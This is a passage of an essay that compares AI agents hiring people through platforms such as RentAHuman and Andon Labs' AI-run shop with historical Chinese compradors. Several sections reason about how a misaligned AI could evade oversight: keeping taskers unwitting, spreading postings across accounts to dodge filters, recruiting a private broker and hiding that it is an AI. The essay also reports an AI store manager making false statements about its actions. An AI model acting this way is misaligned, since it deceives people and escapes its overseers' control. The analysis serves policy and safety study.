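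Very few of these jobs led to a completed hire. On 20 February, 168 postings were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned, 9 partly filled and 37 completed. Of the 37 completed postings, 35 recorded no filled place, because posters could close a job without hiring anyone. Some of these posters may have taken free work from applicants, as happened to the researcher, and others may have lost interest. The paper also states that 97.4 per cent of postings were at least partly filled, which cannot be right when more than half were still open. The figure seems to come from dividing 295 filled places by 303 postings. The postings offered 12,049 places, so about 2.4 per cent were filled. Another table in the paper gives 0.8 per cent.

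The paper reports 50,953 applications for the work, although its breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953. Either total works out to about a hundred or more applications for each filled place. The median posting drew 29 applications, and the most popular drew 7,815.

### Abuse and simple filters

The two researchers read all 303 postings separately and marked those that looked like abuse. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then sorted the suspicious postings into six categories.

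| Category of abuse | Postings | Median pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | $10 |
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 |
| Artificial social-media engagement | 5 | $1 |
| Misuse of referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Getting round login security | 1 | $60 |

The reconnaissance category is broad and includes the calls to the library. The researchers also classified a request to meet someone at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink as reconnaissance or delivery. Krook quotes evidently the same posting, in which an AI agent explains that "my human David" would like a Pepsi. The researchers had a point, since an AI agent could use the same kind of request to send a stranger to someone's door for a worse reason. But the count of twelve overstates how much spying people were buying on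 the site.

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple rules, based on keywords and thresholds, to see whether the site could have caught the abuse. One rule flagged offers of many places at low pay, and another flagged requests to move the conversation to a private messaging service. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, of which the researchers judged 51 abusive and one harmless. They do not explain why the total of 51 differs from the 35 postings in the six categories.

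The result is this clean partly because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings and then tested them on the same postings. They acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request or split a large job into smaller ones. The test still shows that much of the early abuse was crude enough for simple filters to catch, and the researchers saw no sign that the site had such filters.

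### Sign-ups and finished jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. In June 2026 a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *700 ألف موظف يعملون لدى رجل الأعمال "الذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026), put the number at about 700,000. In early December RentAHuman claimed on its front page to have more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries.

These figures count people who filled in a form. The first figure works out to about 1,800 registered workers for each of the 295 filled places in the February sample. The December front page lists how many profiles and countries the site has and how many publications have featured it, but not how many jobs have been completed. Krook notes that some users have called the site a scam, and describes many of its early customers as coders and opportunists looking for something to post online.

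RentAHuman was still online in December. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), an Argentine press report from October, describes the jobs as usually brief. The December front page also advertises to human customers, offering people to hold signs on busy corners, compare designs, test products and supply data. It now resembles an ordinary errand site that software can also use to hire people. The February sample does not show how many jobs people have finished since then, and the company has an obvious reason to publish that number if it is large.

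### Luna and the staff of Andon Market

Regular work needs an employer, and software cannot be one. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, builds tests of how well AI models run things such as vending machines and radio stations, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. It is also behind Andon Market, the shop that the AI agent Luna manages. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

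Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the shop's brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games.

Moneywise reported that Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants with its camera off. One of the two people it hired, Felix Johnson, told USA TODAY that he had been wary because of AI scams. His caution was reasonable, since an applicant who hears only a voice has little evidence that the job is real. An employee who comes to work every day soon learns who or what is giving the orders, but a tasker on RentAHuman might never find out.

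OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists other early problems: Luna made false statements about its own actions, surveilled workers, and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. The monitor draws on press reports and uses AI to write its summaries, so its wording deserves some caution.

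**The first dismissal.** In August Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. It gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

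Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI managers are ruthless. The AI agent wrote a sensible rule but did not apply it until a person intervened. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) connects the dismissal with the shop's financial losses, but nothing in Stan's account suggests that losing a worker who was usually late cost the shop much.

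Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's launch announcement: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," followed by "For now." Petersson told USA TODAY that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, but Moneywise reported that the company's staff still approve significant purchases. Luna is therefore less independent than the publicity suggests, particularly where mistakes would be most expensive.

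Thirteen days after the opening, Luna's post *On Running a Real Business* reported growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a book club. It also warned that novelty would bring customers in only once. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a report by the news site SFGate, whose visitor found no customers and a business losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company does benefit from the publicity, even when it is about the shop's failures. In September Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others.

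The company's second business, a café in Stockholm, started better. An AI agent called Mona advertised for baristas, read their applications, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported brisk trade two weeks after the opening. But according to Willison (2026), Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode in it. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

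The staff in both businesses did the physical work and also caught mistakes that the software could not detect, because they were in the room and knew what things were for. A misaligned AI running a workshop or a warehouse would need the same help. But an employee who could explain why the eggs would explode would also know enough to question the AI's other orders.

### Errands with a hidden purpose

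A tasker sees much less than a barista does. Krook's paper is about what follows when an AI agent organises a crime through people who each do one small part of it.

Under English law, which Krook mainly discusses, a person is normally guilty of a serious crime only if they commit the forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, such as intent. Someone who commits the act without knowing what they are doing is an innocent agent, and the law treats the person who set them to work as the one who committed the crime. In *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. The wife was not guilty, because she did not know about the poison.

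An AI agent can create innocent agents by dividing a plan into ordinary errands. In one of Krook's examples, a user wants to rob a bank, and the AI agent hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it to an address. The user is guilty, but the taskers, who need not know about the bank, are innocent.

The doctrine fails when nobody behind the taskers has a guilty mind. Krook imagines a user who asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company, arrange its finances and run the meetings. The user never intended a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. That leaves only the taskers, whose guilt depends on what they knew, a situation Krook calls a responsibility gap.

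Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each and finds clear liability in only one of the twenty combinations, no liability in nine, and liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in the other ten. These totals make the liability gap look wider than it is, because the AI agent is a party in every scenario and is never liable, which accounts for five of the nine. A victim needs a court to be able to hold someone responsible, and in most of the scenarios someone is at least potentially liable, often the tasker.

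A tasker who helps with a crime is guilty as an accessory only if they know the essential facts that make the act a crime, a rule Krook takes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950). They need not know the whole plan. If an AI agent tells a man that its user intends to rob a bank and asks him to train the user with a gun, he is an accessory if he does so. Someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

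If nobody can identify the user, who may have hidden behind false accounts or used a model that requires no account, the tasker may be the only person the police can find. Krook expects this to tempt the police to blame the tasker. The tasker could also be their best witness, since the AI agent's messages may show what its user ordered and what the agent decided by itself.

A misaligned AI would have good reason to keep its taskers ignorant of its plans, since people who think they are doing an ordinary job have no reason to refuse or report it. But ignorance also makes them less useful. Suppose an AI sends someone to collect a hard drive from an office, and the receptionist asks which department he works for. A tasker who knows nothing will probably tell the truth or go home. An accomplice could invent an answer, but he would knowingly be committing a crime and might be tempted to go to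 the police. An AI that relies on unwitting taskers is therefore limited to jobs that look innocent at every step.

**Who should pay.** Krook rejects the idea of punishing AI agents, because a user could simply start a new copy. He proposes several other changes to the law:

- Users would face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares a user who releases a dangerous AI agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal that escapes.
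- Users who deliberately bypass an AI system's safety restrictions would commit an offence.
- Developers would be liable as companies for a careless safety culture, and strictly liable when their systems cause large-scale harm, much as chemical manufacturers are for pollution.
- Taskers would also face strict liability for commonly known risks, and courts might gradually require them to take reasonable care when they work for AI agents.

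Strict liability makes more sense for developers than for taskers, because developers can test their systems and change them. If one errand in a thousand is part of a crime and the tasker who did it must pay a $10,000 fine, the expected cost is $10 per errand, out of a typical fee of $25. Taskers could do little to reduce that cost, since the criminal errand looks like the other 999. Many would demand more money or stop working, and almost all of the burden would fall on legitimate errands.

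A duty to take reasonable care is fairer, because it penalises only those who ignore a warning sign. Krook gives the example of an AI agent asking a tasker to accept a huge transfer of money. But even a cautious tasker would have trouble recognising some of the other risks. If a platform labels every poster as human, taskers cannot tell which posters are AI agents, so they cannot take special care with them.

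Krook's proposals leave out the platform, although it can see more than any tasker. If one account hires five people for five errands, the platform can see all five, while each tasker sees only their own. It can also link the account's postings by account number, even if the display name changes. In the February sample, the 99 postings from software channels came from only 28 accounts, and one employee could have reviewed all of them in a day. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that platforms label software posters accurately, require a person's approval for riskier postings and stop posters from withdrawing payment once people have applied. These measures would also protect taskers, who bear the legal risk of jobs whose purpose they cannot see.

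### Tasker or broker

A tasker who earns $25 for photographing a house is doing the job of a comprador's porter. Taskers and compradors are both local people paid to do things an outsider cannot. But a comprador did not carry the cotton cloth from the wharf himself. He hired porters, who had no need to know who was buying the cloth or at what price.

A foreign firm that lost its comprador could lose its customers, its staff and its guarantee against bad debts. An AI agent that loses a tasker can turn to the next applicant, and in February there were about a hundred applicants for every filled place. But if the platform closes the agent's account, the agent loses access to every tasker on the site. The broker that recruits, vouches for and pays the workers is therefore a closer match for the comprador than the tasker is.

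RentAHuman does these things only in a limited way. It collects profiles, verifies some identities, and holds the money until the poster approves the work. But a comprador might have to make good his staff's thefts, whereas RentAHuman does not compensate anyone for a tasker's mistakes. If a tasker photographs the wrong house, the AI agent can withhold payment, but the platform pays nothing. Its endorsements of posters were also unreliable, since Mehta and Deshkumar found its "certified" badge on several abusive postings. The platform also serves every customer in the same way, whereas a comprador used his own judgement on behalf of one firm.

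Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff, guarantees their wages and bears the losses. Suppliers and employees who would not rely on Luna's promises can rely on the company's, as dealers in Shanghai relied on a comprador they knew. But Andon Labs also supplied the capital and can switch Luna off, which no comprador could do to a foreign firm. Luna manages the local business with the company's money. In an AI-run shop, then, the sponsoring company has the foreign firm's capital and authority and acts as guarantor, as the comprador did, while the AI agent does much of the comprador's daily work.

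Because of this combination, the shop is weak evidence about a misaligned AI that has escaped its owners. No company would openly back such an AI. It could use a marketplace, but only for jobs that need no guarantor and look harmless to the site's operator. Governments could more easily supervise a few marketplaces than hundreds of thousands of taskers. An AI could respond by spreading its postings over many accounts and sites, but it would have to open and fund each account and keep it from attracting attention.

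An AI system could also recruit its own broker. For example, it might offer a monthly fee to a tasker who has done good work on several jobs, in return for finding other workers. He would hire his cousins and former colleagues, pay them in cash and take responsibility if something went missing. They would trust him and might never hear of the AI. He would be a comprador in nearly the full sense, but no published case yet shows an AI system with one. The closest case in the February sample is an account that sold software for automating the marketplace and tried to recruit salespeople.

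A private broker would solve the AI's problem with the marketplace because he would have no filters or other customers. But he could not remain an innocent agent for long, because he would see all the errands, including the ones that made sense only together. After a few months, he would have trouble persuading a court that he had never questioned their purpose.

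## Supplying trust and local knowledge

A broker who hired his cousins to work for an AI system would supply both knowledge of the local people and their trust, as compradors did. An AI system needs less of the knowledge than a foreign merchant did. How much it needs the trust depends on what it is trying to do and whose name it can use.

### What a model knows on arrival

A language model trained on vast amounts of text in many languages can write to a Shanghai wholesaler in Chinese, convert units of weight and explain how a letter of credit works. A British partner in the 1860s needed his comprador for all these tasks.

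A model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so an AI system has to look up anything that changes. Javo is a shopping assistant that an Israeli company sells to online retailers. According to *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), it learned how to sell from training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. For information about a particular shop, it searches the retailer's catalogue, stock, prices and policies, which it refreshes every 24 hours.

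Some of the facts that mattered most to a comprador are not published, such as whether a dealer was behind on his rent or a warehouse leaked. An AI system can hire a tasker to photograph the warehouse, but the rent is harder to check. Credit agencies sell reports on many borrowers, though they usually require customers to identify themselves and have a lawful reason to ask, and they may have almost nothing on a small trader. The landlord knows, but will probably tell only someone he trusts, so an AI system needs trust to get this kind of information.

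### Firms that dropped their compradors

Around 1900 several foreign firms tried to manage without compradors. The Japanese trading company Mitsui had at first hired them for the same reasons as the British firms, but it later set out to teach its own staff Chinese. It is therefore the best precedent for a principal that arrives speaking the language.

*三井物産における買弁の廃止と中国人の雇用* (呉, 2018) uses Mitsui's records to show how expensive a comprador's help became. When Mitsui sold Japanese cotton yarn in Hong Kong, the comprador earned 0.75 per cent of the price (0.25 from Mitsui and 0.5 from the buyer) at almost no risk. Mitsui carried the risk and made 0.5 to 0.7 per cent.

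Mitsui started training schemes for young Japanese employees in April 1898 and January 1899, then dismissed its compradors in Shanghai in 1899, Tianjin in 1900, Taipei in 1901 and Hong Kong in 1902 (Yamafuji, *Organization and Credit Risk Management*). Employees who had learned the trade at Mitsui itself were more important to this change than the trainees' language lessons. Yamafuji (2009) points out in *Abolishment of the comprador system* that the trainees were still in training when the Shanghai branch dismissed its comprador in July 1899. The branch saved the comprador's salary and commission and gained more trading partners.

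Much of the compradors' work passed to other Chinese employees, and in one trade Mitsui hired more compradors.

| Task | Who did it for Mitsui under the new policy |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether customers would pay | Chinese "runners" who called on merchants and reported back, about three in Shanghai and seven in Taipei |
| Telling good money from bad | Four or five Chinese cashiers in Shanghai |
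| Selling cotton goods in Yingkou, in the north-east | A Chinese manager in a rented shop |
| Trading in Zhangjiakou, a town closed to foreign business | Three Chinese employees in charge, with one Japanese supervisor |
| Lending to sugar mills in Taiwan | Compradors, including some who already worked for rival exporters |

Mitsui had the most trouble with credit. Its Xiamen office had relied on its comprador to check customers, and business slumped after he left. In 1904 the acting manager of the Hong Kong branch, which oversaw Xiamen, told his colleagues that he was looking for a way to use an intermediary again. In Shanghai, the cotton desk hired a runner who had worked in a traditional Chinese bank and knew people in the others. A Japanese employee with excellent Chinese could have asked those bankers the same questions, but he would probably have learned less. Foreign banks had a similar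 weakness. Moazzin (2019), in *Sino-Foreign Business Networks*, found that Chinese entrepreneurs profited from the gaps between what foreign and Chinese banks knew.

Taiwan's sugar mills were too poor to start the season without a loan. A Mitsui investigator concluded in 1904 that lending to them directly would take a lot of staff time and leave bad debts scattered across the island, with nobody responsible for the whole. Mitsui therefore left the lending to compradors. Each had his own group of mills, so the company had to sign up more compradors to get more sugar.

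Fluent staff also could not protect Mitsui from the Chinese boycotts of Japanese goods that began in 1908. A Japanese newspaper correspondent wrote in 1922 that one Japanese merchant in Shanghai suffered badly in a boycott because he had isolated himself by dropping his comprador. This is thin evidence, since the boycotts had political causes that no comprador could remove. A personal relationship did clearly help in 1919, when Shanghai dockworkers refused to handle Japanese cargo but a foreman named Rong Kui kept Mitsui's cargo moving even after someone threatened to bomb him.

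The British firm John Swire & Sons reduced its dependence on compradors without teaching its managers Chinese. *Compradors, Firm Architecture and the ‘Reinvention’ of British Trading Companies* (Cox, Huang and Metcalfe, 2003) traces the change to the sugar trade, where compradors were making large hidden profits and dealers in the treaty ports were playing Swire off against its Japanese competitors. In 1906 Swire appointed two Chinese merchant houses in Manchuria as agents. They worked on commission and agreed to sell only Swire's sugar, and European staff came to inspect them.

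The agents in Manchuria took 26,507 piculs of sugar in 1908 (a picul is about 60 kilograms) and 64,767 in 1910. Swire then extended the system across most of China, and by 1922 more than 300 agents were taking over a million piculs a year. Swire never had more than 14 foreign inspectors, who travelled with 13 interpreters and aimed to see each agent three times a year, or about 65 visits a year for each inspector.

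Swire could do without local knowledge at head office because its agents already had local standing. Most were established firms that dealt in sugar or represented a foreign oil or tobacco company. The Mok family, Swire's compradors in Hong Kong, financially backed many of the new agents and kept the sugar trade in two southern provinces. When Mok Kan Sang resigned as comprador in 1931, Swire closed his office and made his brother its Chinese manager for sugar. Other firms made such merchants their partners. According to *The changing nature of Sino-foreign business relationships, 1842-1941* (Cox and Chan, 2000), British-American Tobacco and the Kailan coal mines each formed a joint company with a Chinese merchant whose network they needed.

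These cases suggest that an AI system would have little use for a general manager of its local business, because it can write to customers, compare prices and keep accounts itself. It would still benefit from someone like the runner with friends in the banks, and perhaps an established firm to sell through. But it could hire them separately, so none would control all its dealings and each would have less bargaining power than a comprador.

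Still, Mitsui's branches could do without a general comprador partly because their staff had spent years in the trade and met the people in it. A model starts with the trade's vocabulary and textbook knowledge but no acquaintances. In 1906, when a colleague suggested that Mitsui act as its own soybean wholesaler, the company's manager in Yingkou, Inoue Taizō, said that foreigners could not easily visit Chinese merchants to smoke and drink tea with them. He proposed using Chinese staff and buying the beans under a Chinese name.

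### Dealing with a disclosed AI

Recent experiments have measured how people behave when they know or believe they are dealing with software. The early evidence from sales was discouraging. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in which AI callers offered borrowers a loan renewal. According to Tannenbaum, callers that did not disclose they were AI sold as well as proficient human staff. Disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80 per cent.

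Tannenbaum's own trial, which ran from May to September 2026, gave a very different result. It covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, and Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On 20 of the sites, the trial compared Javo with the live-chat staff during the hours they worked. Of the visitors who messaged Javo, 11.26 per cent went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who messaged a human. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with a human.

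The company that sells Javo ran this trial, and the comparison leaves out anyone who read the word "AI" and never typed a message. If many people did that, the trial overstates how well Javo did. The settings also differ, since shoppers on a website have come to buy, whereas Luo's borrowers received an unexpected offer by phone. The two results are therefore compatible. People will take advice from a disclosed AI in a shop they have chosen, where the retailer is responsible for the goods, but they may still hang up on one that calls them.

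People seem to resist an AI more when it asks them to give something up. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied debt collection at a Chinese lender. The lender took a random sample of overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and gave half to AI callers for the first five days and half to human callers throughout. By day five the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Human callers then took over the AI callers' debts and narrowed the gap to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the next eleven months.

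On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human, and those who did promise broke their promises more often. Poor software explains part of this. The AI callers dated from around 2021, and their conversations were half a minute shorter than those of human callers. But when an inexperienced human made the first call, the harm to repayment disappeared within days, so weak persuasion alone does not explain why the gap after AI calls lasted a year. One possibility is that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which would matter to any AI system that relied on favours.

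*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which found that job applicants were comfortable talking to an AI. The recruitment company in the study was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. It received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviewer said at the start that it was an AI. The main comparison, between the human and AI interviewers, covers 53,660 applications, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

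Applicants interviewed by the AI, Anna, received job offers in 9.73 per cent of cases, against 8.70 per cent for those interviewed by a person. They were 17 per cent more likely to get a job and still hold it a month later. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

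Among applicants who could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI. Only 5 per cent of those assigned to Anna, the AI interviewer, ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98 to 3.30 per cent, which suggests that some applicants had reason to distrust human interviewers. However, the preference may be partly tactical, because applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which summarises a follow-up study, explains that applicants pick the interviewer they expect to look stronger with.

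Anna's success also depended on human recruiters, who reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. The applicants knew this. They were trusting an AI to ask questions on behalf of an employer they had already approached.

Being labelled as AI puts a negotiator at a disadvantage even when nothing else changes. For *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) recruited 2,234 people online in the United States and put them in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group could divide 12 points, worth real money, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen described some as AI, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

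In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Other players left those labelled AI out of deals a little more often, but most of the gap came from giving them smaller shares when they were included. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, the average first offer gave the opponent labelled human 3.3 points and the one labelled AI 2.4.

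Some groups read that the AI was acting on behalf of a person, but this hardly narrowed the gap, which was £0.148 a round compared with £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The data leave room for a modest effect. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, got a partly different result in an Osaka laboratory. Pairs took turns proposing how to split 100 points, which lost value with delay. Participants offered less to an AI model than to a person, and they did not offer significantly more when they learned that the AI's winnings might go to another participant. But they became more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI, since refusing it could cost a real person money.

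If the 18 per cent penalty carried over to ordinary business, an AI paying Marta $1,000 a month to front for it would break even once its gains from negotiation reached about $5,600 a month. Below that, it would do better to disclose that it is an AI and accept the worse terms. But small-stakes dealings between strangers are weak evidence about commercial contracts, and many firms will care more about the price than about who is offering it.

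An AI system could also avoid the penalty by lying about what it is. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on romance scams in which participants exchanged messages with a human and an AI for seven days. Both followed the same scam playbook, and the AI was instructed never to admit that it was an AI. By the end, participants trusted the AI more than the human, and 46 per cent complied with its request, significantly more than complied with the human's. When the AI made a mistake that might have exposed it, participants readily accepted an excuse such as forgetfulness. An AI that can hide what it is can therefore sound warm and sincere without a human intermediary, but it still needs one when somebody asks to meet, checks an identity document or telephones a mutual friend.

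### Where a person still has to appear

**Notaries.** A notary has to confirm that the person signing a document is the one it names and is signing willingly. The signer must therefore appear with identity papers, in person or, where the law allows it, by video. Marta could sign a deed before a notary who does not know her. Posters on RentAHuman were already offering money to people who would pose as someone else. As forged video improves, more institutions may insist on meeting in person, which would make a willing person more valuable to an AI.

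**Banks.** Opening an account also takes only a person with the right documents and plausible answers. Borrowing a large sum is harder, because the lender checks a named borrower's record over many years. An AI system cannot build such a record for itself. If it pays Marta's bills on time for a decade, her credit improves. To borrow sooner, it would have to find someone whose record is already good, and that person would have more to lose than Marta.

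**Elected bodies.** An AI system can draft an amendment and the speech for it, but only a member can vote. The public elected her to cast that vote, and she cannot sell it as Marta sells her signature. Her influence on colleagues depends on years of kept promises and returned favours, which a successor would not inherit. To win her vote, an AI would have to persuade her, either openly, through someone she already listens to, or perhaps as the assistant she uses to prepare for meetings. *A race to belief* (2025) found that participants favoured AI informants on factual questions and human ones on social questions. She might let software explain a budget to her and still ask an old friend whether to trust the minister who wrote it.

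Where trust depends on personal networks, even a person with a spotless record may be turned away without an introduction. Foreign firms also had to rely on introductions. According to Cox and Chan, they first chose compradors by reputation, but from the 1850s a new man usually needed an existing comprador to pledge money on his behalf. These pledges linked men from the same home districts and helped Cantonese merchants keep the best positions until the 1870s, while able outsiders with nobody to vouch for them had little chance.

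Vouching works because the person vouching has something to lose. If a banker introduces a swindler to his friends, they will stop taking his calls. A disclosed AI cannot offer this assurance because it has no standing among those friends to lose. A disguised AI can build a reputation online but would struggle to explain why nobody has ever met it. An AI would therefore have to recruit someone who already belonged to the network. That person could then introduce others, so the first recruit would be much harder to find than the fifth. But if the group learned whom he was working for, everyone he had introduced would also come under suspicion.

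An organisation can vouch for an AI in much the same way, often without meaning to. Javo's customers trusted the shops that had installed it, and Anna's applicants trusted the recruitment company. A misaligned AI inside such a service would have the customers' trust from the first day. It would need other people to vouch for it only if it left the service or sought something that the company's name could not get.

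## Pay, guarantees and monitoring

A person with the standing to introduce an AI system to bankers and suppliers is also well placed to cheat it. Foreign firms in China had this problem with their compradors. Cox and Chan call the comprador's office a "firm within a firm". Its staff took orders from him, and the foreign partner knew little about the Chinese side of the business beyond what he chose to report. If he said a dealer had paid $100 a bale when the dealer had paid $103, the partner could not easily find out. Merchants called money kept back this way "squeeze".

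Account books were of limited use for monitoring compradors. The Hongkong Weekly Press reported a lawsuit over a guarantee for the comprador of the Imperial Bank of China, in which the judge asked why nobody had noticed a shortfall at once. The barrister H. E. Pollock replied that making sense of a comprador's books would take considerable investigation.

Firms could see even less when they bought goods inland. Jardine, Matheson and other large houses gave trusted Chinese buyers large sums of money, or opium, to exchange for tea and silk. These men could overstate what they had paid, or trade for themselves with the firm's money. Cox and Chan link the compradors' growing hold on this trade with the foreign houses' retreat from it. Jardine, Matheson gave up much of its direct trading in the 1870s, and Butterfield and Swire lost money on trading for most of the century's last thirty years before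 abandoning it in 1902.

### Salary, commission and security

Firms usually paid a comprador a fixed salary plus a commission. The commission gave him a reason to sell more, but little reason to report prices honestly. If he sold goods for $103 at a 1 per cent commission, reporting the true price instead of $100 would earn him three cents more in commission, but reporting $100 would let him keep the three-dollar difference.

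Firms therefore also wanted the comprador to have something to lose. According to *Cantonese Compradors*, firms stopped accepting a recommendation alone after 1842 and came to expect a personal guarantee. Besides answering for Chinese buyers' debts, a comprador might have to provide a cash deposit, a mortgage on his property or a third person's promise to cover losses he caused. Wong Kong, comprador to Smith, Archer & Co. in Hong Kong, directed in his will that if any of his sons became a comprador, the trustees were to stand surety for him for up to $5,000.

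Cox and Chan found that guarantors' pledges protected firms when a comprador went bankrupt but did nothing to stop embezzlement and squeeze. A guarantor pays only for losses that someone has discovered, so a firm that never learns the real price of a bale cannot make a claim.

Many contracts also banned the comprador from trading on his own account without the firm's consent. The ban was hard to enforce and could backfire, because the compradors who brought in the most business usually had businesses of their own. Private trade could also leave the firm with the comprador's debts. Motono's *The Import Sales Contract System in Shanghai 1903–1918* explains that compradors bought Chinese goods on credit for themselves, and sellers treated the rich foreign firm as standing behind them. When a comprador failed to pay, the sellers could typically force the British firm to pay in full. Motono's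 *A Burden of British Mercantile Firms Doing Business in China* traces this dispute from its start in 1866 through every later financial panic. The last case began in Hankou in 1902 and reached the Privy Council in London, which ruled on it in 1907.

Firms still wanted the comprador's guarantee, because suing a Chinese dealer was often useless. In one of Motono's cases, the American Trading Company won a judgment in Shanghai's Mixed Court over 92,181.69 taels of silver owed for cotton goods. It collected 6,000 taels, less than 7 per cent. The court's messengers had taken a large bribe and warned the dealer's partners, who fled.

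### Two guarantees that failed

The wording of a guarantee could commit a comprador to far more than he expected. *The Liability of Compradores* (1908), a report of a Hong Kong hearing, describes the contract between Chan Kee and the merchant house David Sassoon & Co. Chan Kee collected his commission from the firm's Chinese buyers and sellers. In return he had to cover any loss on business with Chinese customers, whether "by reason of breach of contract or otherwise howsoever". His barrister argued that, read literally, this made him pay for losses from the firm's own speculation. If the firm imported yarn at $200 a bale and the price fell to $100, he would owe it $100 a bale, and if it gambled on the exchange rate and lost, he would owe that too.

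Such a guarantee gives the firm the same bad incentive that a commission gives the comprador, because a firm that cannot lose has little reason to choose its contracts carefully. The firm's barrister claimed that the firm could make contracts without the comprador's knowledge and still charge him for the losses. The judge suggested that the comprador might be liable only for deals on which he earned commission, and reserved his decision.

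A much larger case came before the same court that December. S. J. David & Co., which sold cotton yarn, had hired Chan Ut Chiu in 1902. According to The Hongkong Telegraph's *A Yarn Dispute* (1908), the firm's barrister told the court that it could not judge Chinese dealers, so it paid Chan a salary and commission to do so. The dealers agreed to buy yarn but failed to take delivery, and some closed their shops. The firm claimed $648,816.67 from Chan. He had deposited $55,000 in cash and mortgaged property apparently worth about the same, so the security covered roughly a sixth of the claim.

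The rest depended on two badly drafted documents, described in the China Overland Trade Report's *A Compradore's Liability* (1908). The mortgage listed the losses Chan had to cover, but only as conditions for getting his property back. A separate agreement made him responsible for whatever he owed under the mortgage, but the mortgage contained no personal promise to pay the firm's losses on Chinese customers. The Chief Justice held that the firm could take the property but could not sue Chan for the remainder. He also ordered the firm to return the deposit, according to The Hongkong Telegraph's *The Yarn Dispute* (1908).

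The firm appealed, and in August 1909 the Full Court reversed the decision. It read the two documents together and found that Chan had accepted unlimited personal liability (China Overland Trade Report, *A Compradore's Liabilities*, 1909). The parties still had to agree on the amount, and Chan's barrister said he had a dozen or two more defences. Chan had also petitioned for bankruptcy, although the court had made no order on his petition, and the firm could recover no more from him than he was able to pay.

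The Hongkong and Shanghai Bank suffered a simpler default. Its first comprador, Lo Pak-sheung, served from 1865 until his death in 1877. His interests outside the bank included chartering ships, general trade, dealing in gold and running a Chinese bank, according to the University of Hong Kong's *滙豐銀行首任買辦羅伯常 Hongkong Bank's first comprador Lo Pak-sheung*. His son Lo Hok Pung took over the post and speculated less wisely. According to *Chinese Elite in Hong Kong*, he put $30,000 into starting a newspaper in 1885, and within a year had spent it all and had to sell. In 1892, after several larger ventures had failed, he absconded with over a million dollars of the bank's assets. Newspapers of the time reported that figure, which may be too high or too low. His disappearance seems to have set off a crisis among Chinese banks and firms in Hong Kong and Shanghai.

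### Why a comprador would give a guarantee

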